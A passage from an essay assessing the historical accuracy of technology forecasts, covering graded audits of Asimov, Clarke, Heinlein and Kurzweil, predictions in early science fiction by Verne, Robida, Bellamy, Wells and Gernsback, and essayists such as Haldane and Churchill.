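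Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein differ more clearly on the difficult predictions, which make up 40% of Asimov's scored predictions, 28% of Heinlein's and only 9% of Clarke's. They did about equally well on the easier ones, with Asimov and Heinlein each getting 42% right and Clarke 45%. Heinlein's low score therefore comes almost entirely from his 17 difficult predictions, of which he got one right.

Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on easy ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the ratings measure difficulty. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Scorers knew what had happened, so they may also have been more willing to rate a prediction as difficult if it had come true, though Heinlein's 16 difficult misses are evidence against this.

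All three men were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy or culture. Across the three, 51% of the purely technological predictions came true, compared with 35% of the others. Wise found the same pattern in American predictions made before 1940.

Asimov's score of five out of six in the strictest group proves very little because it rests on so few predictions. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying accuracy reasonably compatible with this score, runs from about 44% to 97%. Someone tossing a coin for each prediction would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time. Asimov also made four ambiguous predictions in this group, and counting them as wrong lowers his score to five out of ten.

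In its own summary, Arb reports a "strict tech accuracy" of 57% for Asimov, 48% for Clarke and 36% for Heinlein. All three are lower than Karnofsky's figures for technology, and Asimov's lead over Clarke shrinks from 22 points to nine. The main reason is probably that Arb's sheet counts ambiguous predictions as resolved but not as strictly correct. Asimov had eight ambiguous predictions about technology, so applying this rule to Karnofsky's counts would give him 11 out of 23, or 48%. Clarke would get 43% and Heinlein 35%. These results are slightly below Arb's, perhaps because Karnofsky left out the short-range predictions and Arb kept correcting its data.

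### What the hits and misses look like

Two of Asimov's hits are predictions he made in 1964 about 2014. He wrote that "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars" by then, though people would be working on a crewed expedition. He also expected telephones to have screens that people could use for "studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". Karnofsky thinks the second prediction would have been impressive even in 2004.

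Asimov wrongly expected vehicles to avoid touching the surface, with even ground travel taking place "a foot or two off the ground". Clarke wrote in 1949 that there would be "robot explorers dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. By that year the United States had operated two stationary landers there.

Some correct predictions were much easier to make than Asimov's about the telephone. Clarke correctly predicted in 1950 that the first craft to survey the planets would probably be crewless and carry television equipment, but Karnofsky did not find this especially bold. He noted that many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would be unexciting, and that others concerned details of rocketry. Heinlein got credit for predicting that nobody would travel through time. He also predicted that by 2000 people would know a great deal about how the brain works but would not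 have explained consciousness, which Karnofsky considered one of Heinlein's better predictions.

### Arguments over the grades

Arb published its scoring sheets and offered $5 for each cell that readers persuaded it to change. One reader challenged several of Heinlein's scores, including the one for his 1949 claim that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb had marked this wrong, and the reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. Arb's data collector replied that Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people, because in the lead-up to the claim a married couple discuss visiting an elderly aunt on the Moon. Given that context, the low score seems fair.

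The same reader had more success challenging the score for Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar net and an electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb had marked it right, apparently because of autopilots and an airborne military command post. It agreed to change the score to ambiguous, although the reader thought the prediction was wrong. Another reader asked why Asimov would have predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. Asimov's passage mentioned only the year 3000, but Arb had mistakenly given it the date that most of the book was about. Arb removed the prediction from the scored list.

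Other scores on Arb's sheet look doubtful. Clarke's 1986 book predicted large-scale aquaculture by 2019, and Arb marked this wrong, although fish farms by then supplied about half of the fish that people ate. The same book described 1973 to 1993 as a period with "no tangible progress in space exploration". Arb marked this right, but two Viking craft landed on Mars in 1976, and Voyager 2 flew past Uranus in 1986 and Neptune in 1989. The second score does not affect Karnofsky's tables, because the prediction extended only seven years ahead.

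Assigning dates to undated predictions also caused problems. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote that surgeons would certainly one day be able to operate "a world away from their patients". He gave no year, so Arb assigned 1997 and marked the prediction wrong, noting that remote surgery was "rare and dodgy". In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Whether Clarke was right depends on the date chosen and on how common remote surgery must be to count.

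Hit rates also depend on how a scorer divides the text. Clarke wrote one sentence in 1986 listing the jobs that robots would do by 2019, and Arb split it into at least five predictions. It counted robots as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear power plant inspectors as four hits, and robots as companions as a miss, though these were arguably all one idea. Confidence intervals assume that predictions succeed or fail independently, so they understate the uncertainty when several predictions come from one sentence.

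Dan Luu, who had graded a different set of futurists, thought Arb and Karnofsky had been too generous and would have counted near misses as misses. Luu also objected that many of the entries marked "unambiguously right" could not have turned out wrong. One was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Another said a development "may well" happen, and a third said the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent, which only extended an existing trend.

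The objection about near misses has a limited effect, because counting every ambiguous prediction as a failure lowers the combined hit rate by only seven percentage points. The objection about vague predictions could matter more, but nobody has rescored the whole collection without the vague entries. The reader who challenged Heinlein's scores had made a similar criticism, and Arb's data collector agreed that most entries were extremely far from the precisely worded questions that forecasters use today.

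Luu also accepted that the three novelists would still score significantly higher than the futurists in Luu's study, the best of whom got 10%. Two of those futurists were physicists, Michio Kaku and Gerard O'Neill. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists for *Visions* (1997) and argued that its predictions were more reliable than those of journalists and science fiction writers because they came from people who helped to create the technology. Luu graded roughly the first half of the book and put its accuracy at 3%. O'Neill, who expected many space colonies by about 2010, got none of his few checkable predictions right.

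The novelists' higher scores may not mean they predicted better, because Luu graded much more strictly than Arb did. Kaku was writing mainly about 2020 and later, and two physicists who wrote popular books about the future are not a fair sample of working scientists. A proper comparison would need one grader to score both groups by the same rules.

Language models might make such audits cheaper. In 2025 Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tested them on a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between six and 17, depending on the run. A later model, o1, was more consistent, finding between 12 and 17. In a typical run, o1 found ten of Arb's 14 and gave seven of them the same score as Arb.

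Two of the four it missed were about birth rates and population policy, which it may have left out as unrelated to technology. The other two, about a space station and a return to the Moon, it had probably merged with similar predictions. The models generally graded more harshly than Arb, and Spicer adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the scores closer together. Seven out of ten therefore probably overstates how often a separate grader would agree with Arb. Both models are now out of date. Newer ones might be more consistent, but their results would still depend on what they counted as one prediction.

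### Kurzweil and his graders

Several people have scored the predictions of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, so his record shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on the grader. Kurzweil built a machine that reads printed text aloud to blind people and developed commercial speech recognition systems. He believes that technology improves at an accelerating rate, and his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years. The table gives the share of predictions that each grader counted as right, including partly or nearly right ones where the grader allowed for them.

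| Grader | Predictions scored | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | 42% |
| A second volunteer group, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105, for 2019 | about 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

Kurzweil first scored his predictions in reply to a blogger who had listed seven apparent failures. He said that 89 of the 108 predictions were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102. His later and better-known count, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), was 127 out of 147, including 12 near misses.

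In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, examined how Kurzweil defended individual predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and maintained that they were. Rennie cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would have only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest of the semiconductor market by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted that eyeglasses would contain computer displays. He counted this as correct because some existed, and said he had never claimed that they would be common. He counted his prediction about telephone calls between speakers of different languages as correct because translation apps had appeared at the end of 2009.

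Rennie also argued that some of Kurzweil's real successes were not very difficult. One example is the 1990 prediction, which Kurzweil's admirers praise, that people would use portable computers to reach networks of information. According to IEEE Spectrum, the French were already using almost three million terminals in 1987 to look up telephone numbers and talk to strangers. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had described a networked society in 1984, and Gibson has said he knew nothing about computers when he wrote it.

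Armstrong (2013) recruited volunteers for *Assessing Kurzweil* to get a more independent view. They rated 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle, and judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. Volunteers from Youtopia, a website where people earned points for helping others, received the same statements and instructions but rated more harshly, judging 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

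Armstrong concluded that even 30% was much better than chance, because these were not simple yes-or-no predictions. He may be right, but when a reader asked, he admitted that there was no good way to work out what chance would be. Some of the predictions were also very easy to get right. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The assessment counted these as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil one out of two even though the only interesting part of the forecast had failed.

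Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which did much worse. By Karnofsky's reading, the volunteers rated 52% of the predictions flatly false, and false and weakly false ratings outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. This fits Fye and colleagues' finding that longer-range forecasts are less accurate, although different volunteers graded the two sets of predictions.

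Luu objected to how Karnofsky read these results. The totals add up all the volunteers' ratings, and since volunteers could skip statements, some statements count for more than others. Luu instead looked at each statement's average rating. Only three of the 105 averages (about 3%) rounded to "true", whereas 12% of the individual ratings were "true".

The objection is stronger for the 2009 predictions than for the 2019 ones. Armstrong's own volunteers for 2009 gave only about 500 ratings, an average of three per statement. For 2019 there were 3,078 ratings out of a possible 3,570, so skipping cannot have distorted the totals much. Averages are also misleading because a statement rounds to "true" only if nearly all the volunteers agree. If two-thirds of them call it true and one-third call it weakly false, the average is 2, or "weakly true". For the same reason, only 32 of the 105 averages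 (30%) round to "false", compared with about half of the individual ratings.

Luu's own score for Kurzweil, four out of 59, comes from a strict reading of a different list, compiled by Wikipedia editors. Luu marked a prediction with several parts wrong unless every part was true. Kurzweil had predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were, but Luu marked the whole prediction wrong because of the word "and". Luu also left a few predictions unchecked because Kurzweil's accuracy was already so low that they would not matter. Including some borderline cases that Luu had left out would raise the score to seven out of 62, or 11%.

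A fair score for Kurzweil's 2009 predictions is probably closer to the volunteers' figures than to his own or Luu's. Kurzweil reached his score by counting products that barely existed as common, and Luu gave no credit for forecasts that were mostly right. But the two volunteer groups' scores differ by as much as Asimov's and Heinlein's. A difference that size means little if different people graded the forecasters, so Crabtree's 80% for Wells does not show that Wells was a better forecaster than Asimov or Clarke.

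Kurzweil's forecasts about speech recognition are a small test of whether builders can predict their own technology. In 1982 he founded a company to make a typewriter that would take dictation, and he expected the machine by 1985. His later book predicted that by 2009 people would create most of their text by speaking. Neither forecast came true on time. Luu, who is no more lenient with these predictions than with the others, thinks computers could take dictation usefully by about 2013, though with major corrections. Kurzweil was right that the technology was feasible, but working on it did not help him predict when it would arrive.

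## What the novels and stories foresaw and missed

Arb left fiction out of its audit of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Anyone scoring a story first has to decide whether its author was making a forecast.

Hugo Gernsback, a New York publisher of radio magazines, was certain that he was predicting future technology. In April 1911 he began a serial, *Ralph 124C 41+*, with a note promising "as accurate a prophesy [sic] of the future" as the growth of science allowed (reprinted in Westfahl, *Evolution of Modern Science Fiction*, 1996). In 1926 he founded *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine devoted to science fiction. In his opening editorial, he credited Verne with predicting the modern submarine "almost down to the last bolt" (Boing Boing, *Hugo Gernsback's introduction to the first issue of Amazing Stories, 1926*, 2016).

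The SF Encyclopedia calls the idea that science fiction is a literature of prediction the public's "most widespread false belief" about the genre. It adds that few of the stories Gernsback published lived up to his editorials. Its argument about Verne is also stronger than the opposing one, because working submarines had existed since at least the eighteenth century. Gernsback himself conceded part of the point in June 1926, when he admitted in *The Lure of Scientifiction* that an author often "does not take his prediction seriously".

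Edward Bellamy, an American journalist, wrote in a postscript to his novel *Looking Backward* that he intended it "in all seriousness, as a forecast". It is fair to judge Bellamy and Gernsback by how accurate their descriptions were. Other writers mainly wanted to amuse or warn their readers, so the dates in their stories deserve less weight.

### Five works scored

The table scores five well-known works on the four parts of a forecast. Several of these verdicts are debatable, especially the mixed ones.

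| Work | Time of the story | Feasibility | Timing | Form | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verne, *Paris in the Twentieth Century* (about 1863) | 1960 | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mixed | Mixed |
| Robida, *Le Vingtième Siècle* (1883) | 1952–53 | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed, with several striking hits |
| Bellamy, *Looking Backward* (1888) | 2000 | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
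| Wells, "The Land Ironclads" (1903) | No date | Right | Cannot be scored | Partly right | Partly right |
| Gernsback, *Ralph 124C 41+* (1911–12) | 2660 | Mixed | Cannot be scored yet | Mixed, but very good on radar | Mostly wrong so far |

Verne's publisher rejected his novel, and it did not appear until 1994 (Los Angeles Times, 1994), so its correct predictions cannot be explained by inventors copying it. His Parisians of 1960 ride in gas-powered cabs and underground trains, and their offices send pictures by telegraph. Open Culture's *Jules Verne Accurately Predicts What the 20th Century Will Look Like* (2016) also lists filling stations, skyscrapers with elevators, electronic music and the electric chair.

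Nobody had invented the telephone, the phonograph or radio when Verne was writing, but several of his machines had recent precedents. Étienne Lenoir had built a gas engine in 1860, and Giovanni Caselli had demonstrated a telegraph that transmitted handwriting and drawings. Verne named both men in the novel. London's first underground railway opened in 1863. Verne foresaw that these novelties would become ordinary, but he was less good at foreseeing how they would change work. The novel's bank has calculating machines the size of pianos, but its clerks still write the accounts by hand in a giant ledger.

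Albert Robida, a French illustrator and satirist, is best known for the *téléphonoscope*, a flat crystal screen that brings plays, news, lessons and shops into the home and also carries video calls. Lange's *Le Vingtième Siècle d'Albert Robida* shows that much of this apparent anticipation of television and the internet was already in print. In 1877 a hoax in the New York Sun described an "electroscope" that would transmit plays and concerts, let merchants display their goods worldwide and let callers see each other's faces. Researchers in Boston, Porto and northern France soon proposed real devices based on selenium, a light-sensitive material. In 1881 crowds in Paris listened to live theatre by telephone. Lange concludes that Robida mainly illustrated other people's ideas.

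Robida did develop those ideas, imagining subscribers who paid to watch plays at home and a newspaper that showed distant wars on a giant outdoor screen. He expected all this to travel by wire, and added wireless to his fiction only in 1925, when it already existed. His timing was closer for television, which existed in 1952 though few French homes had it, than for video calls, which did not become common until the following century.

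His predictions about transport were less successful. Passengers cross France in pneumatic tubes at 1,200 to 1,400 kilometres an hour and fly around Paris in "aerocabs". Lacaze (2015) says in *Albert Robida, maître de l'anticipation* that the tubes also had precedents. London had a pneumatic mail line in the 1860s, which its employees sometimes rode, and New York had a short passenger line in 1870. Lacaze, secretary of a society of Robida's admirers, accepts that the aerocabs were a mistake.

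Bellamy's Boston of 2000 has fewer new machines. Families listen to live concerts by telephone at any hour, although Lange notes that telephone concerts had begun in 1878, ten years before the novel. Shoppers choose from samples and receive their goods by pneumatic tube. They pay with a "credit card", a phrase Bellamy used more than sixty years before Diners Club issued its first card in 1950. The card is a piece of pasteboard, and a clerk pricks out the price of each purchase. It gives access to a citizen's equal share of the national income, so it works more like a prepaid card.

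But Bellamy cared most about his social predictions, and the machines were incidental. In his year 2000, the government owns all industry, everyone works from 21 to 45 for the same income, and money and war have disappeared. None of this was true of the United States in 2000.

"The Land Ironclads" is a much narrower prediction. Wells imagined armoured machines crossing trenches and defeating an army of riflemen. British tanks first went into battle in September 1916, thirteen years after the story appeared. Wells's machines are 80 to 100 feet long and move on pedrails, a real and then recent invention that put feet around the rim of a wheel. The first British tank had a hull about 26 feet long and ran on continuous tracks. In the story the machines win quickly. Real tanks helped to end the deadlock in the trenches, but the war lasted two more years after they first fought.

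The idea wasn't new either, since Robida had drawn "rolling blockhouses" in 1883. In his story, a column of them surprises an enemy by crossing a neutral country on roads thought impassable. Stanway, writing for the University of Warwick, points out that Wells drew on technology that already existed or was in development. She also reports that Winston Churchill publicly credited Wells's story with giving him the confidence to support the first tanks. If so, Wells's prediction came true partly because his story influenced Churchill.

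### The most famous hit and an inflated score

Gernsback's best prediction was radar. In the December 1911 instalment of *Ralph*, the hero searches for a kidnapper's ship by sweeping a beam of radio pulses across space. A metal ship reflects some of the pulses, and the time they take to return helps show its distance. Working radar sets did this in the 1930s.

*Ralph 124C 41+* (Gernsback, 1925) described a form of radar that measured distance by the delay of reflected radio waves. The German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer had already demonstrated in 1904 a device that detected ships by reflected radio waves, so the science fiction writer Fletcher Pratt was wrong to claim, in a foreword to the novel's 1950 edition, that nobody else had come near to conceiving of radar at the time. Using the delay to measure distance was still an impressive step, and the prediction might deserve a 4 on Arb's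 five-point scale of difficulty.

There are good reasons to reject Pratt's estimate that the share of accurate predictions in the novel was "somewhere up in the nineties", which would be by far the best score of any forecaster discussed so far. He was introducing a new edition of Gernsback's book, and some of his matches are very generous. He counted an electric elevator as a hit because electric torpedoes used a similar mechanism, and glass furniture because plastics are "technically, glasses". In the same volume, Gernsback wrote that quite a number of his predictions had come true but that "many more are still unrealized", which implies a score below half.

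Pratt also treated the whole book as dating from 1911, but Gernsback had rewritten and expanded the serial in 1925. Westfahl lists which parts of the later text correspond to the original instalments. Of the 17 predictions for which Pratt gave page numbers, five are in chapters with no counterpart in the serial: rustproof steel, artificial silk and wool, paper made from straw, a radio direction finder and a sound recorder. Stainless steel and rayon were already on sale by 1925, so Pratt seems to have credited Gernsback with predicting existing products.

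Other predictions have come to look more or less accurate over time. Gernsback's characters learn in their sleep, and in 1925 he reported that the US Navy was teaching radio code to sleeping students. Experiments in the 1950s that monitored sleepers' brain waves found little or no such learning. The radio inventor Lee de Forest, who wrote the other foreword, said Gernsback had badly misjudged the future by putting only electric vehicles on the roads. The prediction looked clearly wrong in 1950, but more than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids. The story is set in 2660, so the prediction could still come true.

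### The stories behind the hits

Five famous works cannot show how often science fiction was right, because any such estimate must also count the predictions in forgotten stories.

The eighteen early stories that Bleiler identifies as anticipating television show how hard it would be to calculate a hit rate. They make up about 0.6% of the more than 3,000 stories in his reference book, but most of the others made no prediction about seeing at a distance, so they can't be counted as misses. The eighteen successes were also not independent. Histoire de la télévision's *L'âge du sélénium (1873-1926)* lists a French journalist who described a *téléphonoscope* in 1879, three years before Robida, and an Australian hoax of 1882 about watching a sporting event live. When Gernsback included television in *Ralph* in 1911, the idea had been in newspapers for more than thirty years and he had published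 a technical article about it himself, so he was repeating what informed readers already expected.

The failed predictions are just as repetitive. The magazines of the 1930s were full of death rays, and the SF Encyclopedia describes the possible use of lasers as weapons as a dubious vindication. Counting lasers as death rays would turn dozens of misses into hits. Food pills are easier to judge. In the film *Just Imagine* (1930), New Yorkers of 1980 take their meals as pills. Pills have not replaced meals, because a day's calories would not fit into a few tablets.

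Science fiction also missed the transistor. According to the SF Encyclopedia, writers were so interested in robots that they hardly noticed computers until these were becoming common. Exceptions included Frederik Pohl's "joymaker" of 1965, a portable device that combined a telephone, a credit card, a reference library and a secretary. Hit rates don't include omissions like the transistor, so even a complete count of predictions would overstate how well the genre foresaw technology.

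### Attempts to count

Three recent projects have treated fiction as data, but none reports how often its predictions came true. *Time Horizons of Futuristic Fiction* (Wythoff and Leane, 2025) covers 2,552 English-language works set in the future, including 761 works of prose fiction and 960 films. Wythoff and Leane believe theirs is the first project to measure systematically how fiction depicts the future. A quarter of the works are set within ten years of their release and 58% within fifty, which means that many can now be checked against what happened.

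The dataset has a column for predictions, with notes by Wikipedia volunteers on whether parts of a plot came true. Wythoff and Leane did not score these notes. The notes would also make a poor sample, because volunteers wrote them only for works on one list and chose which details to mention. But someone could draw stories at random from the dataset and score everything in them.

A team at HSE University in Moscow has gone further in identifying individual technologies. Maibakh's *Technologies of the Future in Post-1990 Science Fiction* presents preliminary results for more than 1,300 technologies from over 100 books. A language model extracted the technologies, and more than 20 people checked and coded the results. Each technology received a feasibility score from 1 (least likely) to 5 (already exists). Michael Crichton's average of 3.94 was the highest among authors with at least ten technologies.

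These scores mix what has happened with what the coders think might happen, so 3.94 does not mean that 79% of Crichton's inventions came true. The researchers also told the model to expect at least five to ten technologies in every 100 pages, which may have led it to include trivial ones. They told it to rely only on the book, which cannot show whether a device was later built. Human coders may have corrected some of these errors. The books had to meet criteria such as winning awards, selling well or inspiring adaptations, so they do not represent ordinary science fiction. All of them appeared after 1990, so they provide little evidence about predictions of twentieth-century technology.

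Kott and Perconti came closest to measuring how accurately fiction predicted technology. They checked statements about the weapons of 2020 from five sources, including 12 from Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020* (1991). Peters described a tank with an unmanned gun and a crew of three in the front of the hull, and Russia displayed one in 2015. He also described an aircraft with an electromagnetic gun, which no air force had by 2020.

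The 81 statements scored an average of 0.76 out of 1, with a tested prototype counted as success. Kott and Perconti declined to compare their sources, partly because a novelist's main aim is to entertain, so the novel has no score of its own. Peters was a US Army intelligence officer when he wrote the novel, so a high score for it might have reflected his job more than his imagination.

There is no hit rate for speculative fiction in the twentieth century or any other period, so nobody can say whether novelists' hit rate in their stories was higher or lower than the 44% that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein achieved in their non-fiction.

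### Society and machines

Some defenders of science fiction argue that its strength is predicting how people will live. The SF Encyclopedia says that the genre's predictions about politics and society succeeded slightly more often than those about technology, but gives no count. In non-fiction, however, Wise and Arb found that predictions about social effects did worse than those about technology.

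Robida is the best evidence for the claim. In his books women work as lawyers, journalists and stockbrokers, factories cook meals for busy households, and tourists crowd the coasts. By 1892 he was describing polluted air and rivers where fish could no longer live. He also expected commercial ties to create new reasons for war, rejecting the popular hope that trade would bring peace. Lacaze has a plausible explanation for this success. How people behave depends more on what a technology does for them than on how it works, so a writer who wrongly expects pneumatic tubes can still be right about life with fast travel.

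The explanation has limits, because a writer who imagines the wrong device can also get its consequences wrong. Robida's Parisians enter buildings through the roof because they arrive by air. In his France, a revolution is scheduled every ten years, and criminals live in comfortable retreats with fishing and billiards. Many of his predictions were jokes, including some about women, and readers now tend to count the jokes that came true and forget the others. He also had trends to follow, since women were already earning medical degrees in France when he wrote. The French bar admitted its first women in 1900.

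Some of Verne's social predictions were right, including suburbs, mass higher education and women with careers, but he also thought that weapons would become too dangerous to use. *Jules Verne's 130-Year-Old Look Ahead*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor, lists peace and order among his mistakes. Nuclear deterrence gives his idea about weapons some merit, but it came only after two world wars.

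A stronger example is Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory", written in December 1940. Big Issue praises it for foreseeing a secret American weapons project, an attack on a city from the air in 1945 and a nuclear arms race. Heinlein's weapon was radioactive dust, so he predicted the politics better than the device. But Big Issue doesn't mention that his story ends with an American officer ruling the world as a military dictator. Bellamy made a smaller error of the same kind in a later story about a portable box that reads books aloud and keeps track of appointments. He expected it to improve people's posture because they would no longer bend over a page.

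Social predictions are also easier to match to events, because a reader can describe them at whatever level of detail fits. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) is right if read as predicting that cameras and recording devices would be everywhere, but mostly wrong if read as predicting that a totalitarian state would run them in Britain. Reactor's *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* argues that much of today's surveillance comes from technology companies, advertisers and other people online, and that those who call Orwell prescient are really praising a good metaphor.

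Of the five works scored here, only Robida's was clearly more accurate about society than about machines. Bellamy was much less accurate about society than about machines, Wells was somewhat less accurate, and Verne was at least as accurate about machines as about politics. Radar was developed less than thirty years after Gernsback predicted it, but his weather control and his New York of 200 million people have not become real.

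## What scientists and essayists predicted in print

Essays are easier to score than novels because their authors usually claim that something will happen. Eight well-known forecasters made claims between 1896 and 1955 that are specific enough to check. Five were scientists or inventors: the explosives inventor Hudson Maxim, Thomas Edison, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, and the physicists J. D. Bernal and George Thomson. The other three were essayists: the journalist John Elfreth Watkins, the novelist T. Baron Russell and the politician Winston Churchill.

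Scientists and essayists predicted mainly by extending existing trends. In *Fifty Years Hence* (1931), Churchill described two ways of predicting. A historian looks for a past period like the present and expects a similar sequel, while a scientist projects recent development forward. Churchill thought change had become too fast for the historian's method. In *A Hundred Years Hence* (1905), Russell aimed to predict only what existing tendencies justified. According to The Spectator's *Can Hardly Wait* (1955), Thomson's *The Foreseeable Future* covered only what people could do by developing techniques they already had.

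| Forecaster | Feasibility | Timing | Form | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim (about 1899) | Mostly right | No dates | Mixed | Wrong about cars and aircraft |
| Edison (1896–1926) | Mostly right | Few dates | Mixed | Mixed |
| Haldane (1923) | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Mixed | Mostly wrong so far |
| Bernal (1929) | Mixed | Few dates | Mixed, with striking hits | Wrong so far |
| Thomson (1955) | Mixed so far | Not due until 2055 | Mixed so far | Mixed so far |
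| Watkins (1900) | Mixed | Mixed | Good on communications | Mostly wrong |
| Russell (1905) | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Churchill (1931) | Mostly right | Mostly too early | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |

These verdicts rest on a few predictions from each of eight people whose forecasts others thought worth remembering. The scientists and inventors seem to have been somewhat better judges of feasibility. Churchill did as well as any of them, but he had a scientific adviser, the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann. Hardly anyone predicted dates or social effects well.

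### Energy and light

Russell and Haldane both expected hydrogen to be important, but only Haldane got the physics right. Russell predicted that by about 1950 people would get nearly all their power by splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen and then recombining them. He called this supply inexhaustible, although he also wrote that recombining the gases only returns the energy spent splitting them, which means water could never have been a source of power.

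In *Daedalus or, Science and the future*, expanded from a 1923 lecture, Haldane (1924) predicted that rows of metal windmills would supply England with electricity. On windy days, surplus power would split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which would be stored. On calm days, engines or "oxidation cells", now called fuel cells, would use the gases to generate electricity.

Haldane thought Britain might get its power from wind in 400 years, with stored hydrogen covering calm days. A century later, wind supplied about 30% of Britain's electricity, though gas-fired power stations covered far more of the calm days than hydrogen did. He was right that wind power was feasible but much too cautious about when it would arrive. He also doubted that nuclear energy would ever be commercially useful, but Britain opened a nuclear power station 33 years after he wrote.

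His forecast about lighting was too bold. He called it "a fairly safe prophecy" that light would cost a fiftieth as much within 50 years, because 95% of the radiation from existing lamps was invisible and therefore wasted. But eliminating all that waste would have cut the cost only to a twentieth, so the rest of the saving had to come from cheaper electricity. By 1973 fluorescent tubes gave several times as much light for the same power as the bulbs of 1923, a large improvement but probably well short of what he expected.

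The inventors also wanted to replace coal. The Edison Papers' *Edison's Speculations on the Future* quotes Edison's 1910 argument that people should get all their power from natural forces such as sun, wind and tides once they learned to store electricity. Maxim hoped for a practical sun-powered engine and a cheap storage battery. Invention & Technology's *Things To Come* (1999) still listed both among problems engineers had not completely solved. Solar panels and electric cars have since become cheap enough to sell in very large numbers, so Maxim's record is better now than when the magazine assessed it.

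Churchill wrote that fusing the hydrogen in a pound of water into helium would power a thousand-horsepower engine for a year. Modern figures give about sixteen months, so the physics was sound. He cited "high authorities" for the prospect of new power sources and said that scientists were still looking for a way to start the reaction. Fifty years later, in 1981, nuclear power stations ran on fission, which nobody had discovered when he wrote, and no fusion reactor was producing electricity.

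### Communication and transport

Maxim expected that telephoning Beijing from New York would one day be as easy as telephoning Brooklyn. Watkins made almost the same comparison in the *Ladies' Home Journal* in December 1900. Both men also predicted strawberries as large as apples, moving pictures of distant events and trains that travel two miles a minute. Watkins said he had consulted leading specialists, so both men may have been repeating what experts were saying, or one may have borrowed from the other. Either way, these matches should not count as independent successes for an inventor and a journalist.

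The Saturday Evening Post's *The Predictor Who Got It Right (Mostly)* quotes 17 passages from Watkins's article and treats seven as right, four as partly wrong and six as wrong. The hit rate is 54% if the partly wrong passages are left out, or 41% if they count as failures. The magazine chose which passages to quote, so neither figure is a fair score for the whole article.

Watkins did best on communications. He foresaw wireless telephones, cameras linked to screens thousands of miles away, and colour photographs of a battle in China reaching newspapers within an hour. His failed predictions included an alphabet without C, X or Q, the near-extermination of mosquitoes, and pneumatic tubes that would deliver hot meals and take away the dirty dishes. He also expected ordinary trains to reach 120 miles an hour and express trains 150. Amtrak's Acela, which entered service in December 2000, had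 a top speed of 150 miles an hour, but most American trains never came close to 120.

One of his errors was to predict that Americans' life expectancy would rise from 35 years to 50. It was already 47.8 in 1900, and by 2000 it was 77.

Maxim was too pessimistic about transport. He thought cars could go fast only under "deadly conditions", dismissed aviators as sensationalists and expected faster trains to be the main improvement. *Things To Come* points out that he had struggled to build a car and that his brother Hiram had tried to build a flying machine with little success. If those failures discouraged him, his practical experience made his forecast worse. Russell told a similar story about a "very competent practical electrician" who assured him that nobody would ever store electricity, although inventors had already discovered the principle of the rechargeable battery.

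Practical knowledge could also make people overconfident about a new design. Stewart (1927), an expert on air fighting, predicted in *Aeolus; or, the future of the flying machine* that the autogiro, an aircraft held up by a free-spinning rotor, would become popular for short journeys and compete fiercely with fixed-wing aircraft. He was partly right, since rotor aircraft did find a role in short flights, but these were helicopters, which he had dismissed as obsolete.

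In his 1931 essay "Fifty Years Hence," Churchill predicted wireless telephones with television that would let people join a conversation in any similarly equipped room as if they had put their heads in through the window. This describes a video call well, though few people could make one by 1981. He also thought these devices would make living in cities pointless, but a much larger share of the world's people live in cities today than in 1931.

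In *Technological predictions*, Wang read a selection of forecasts published in the magazine *Popular Mechanics* from 1903 to 1970 and concluded that most of those made before 1950 came true and most later ones did not, except those about communications. Wang warns that the selection is whimsical rather than systematic, but Albright's panel found a similar pattern in Kahn and Wiener's forecasts.

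### Food, medicine and reproduction

Haldane thought H. G. Wells was "a generation behind the time" because his ideas dated from when physics and chemistry were the most exciting sciences. Haldane expected biology to replace them. The physicist Robert Millikan said much the same in 1931, as did the novelist and physicist Gregory Benford in 1987. All three had good reasons, but within 25 years of Haldane's lecture physicists had produced the atomic bomb and the transistor.

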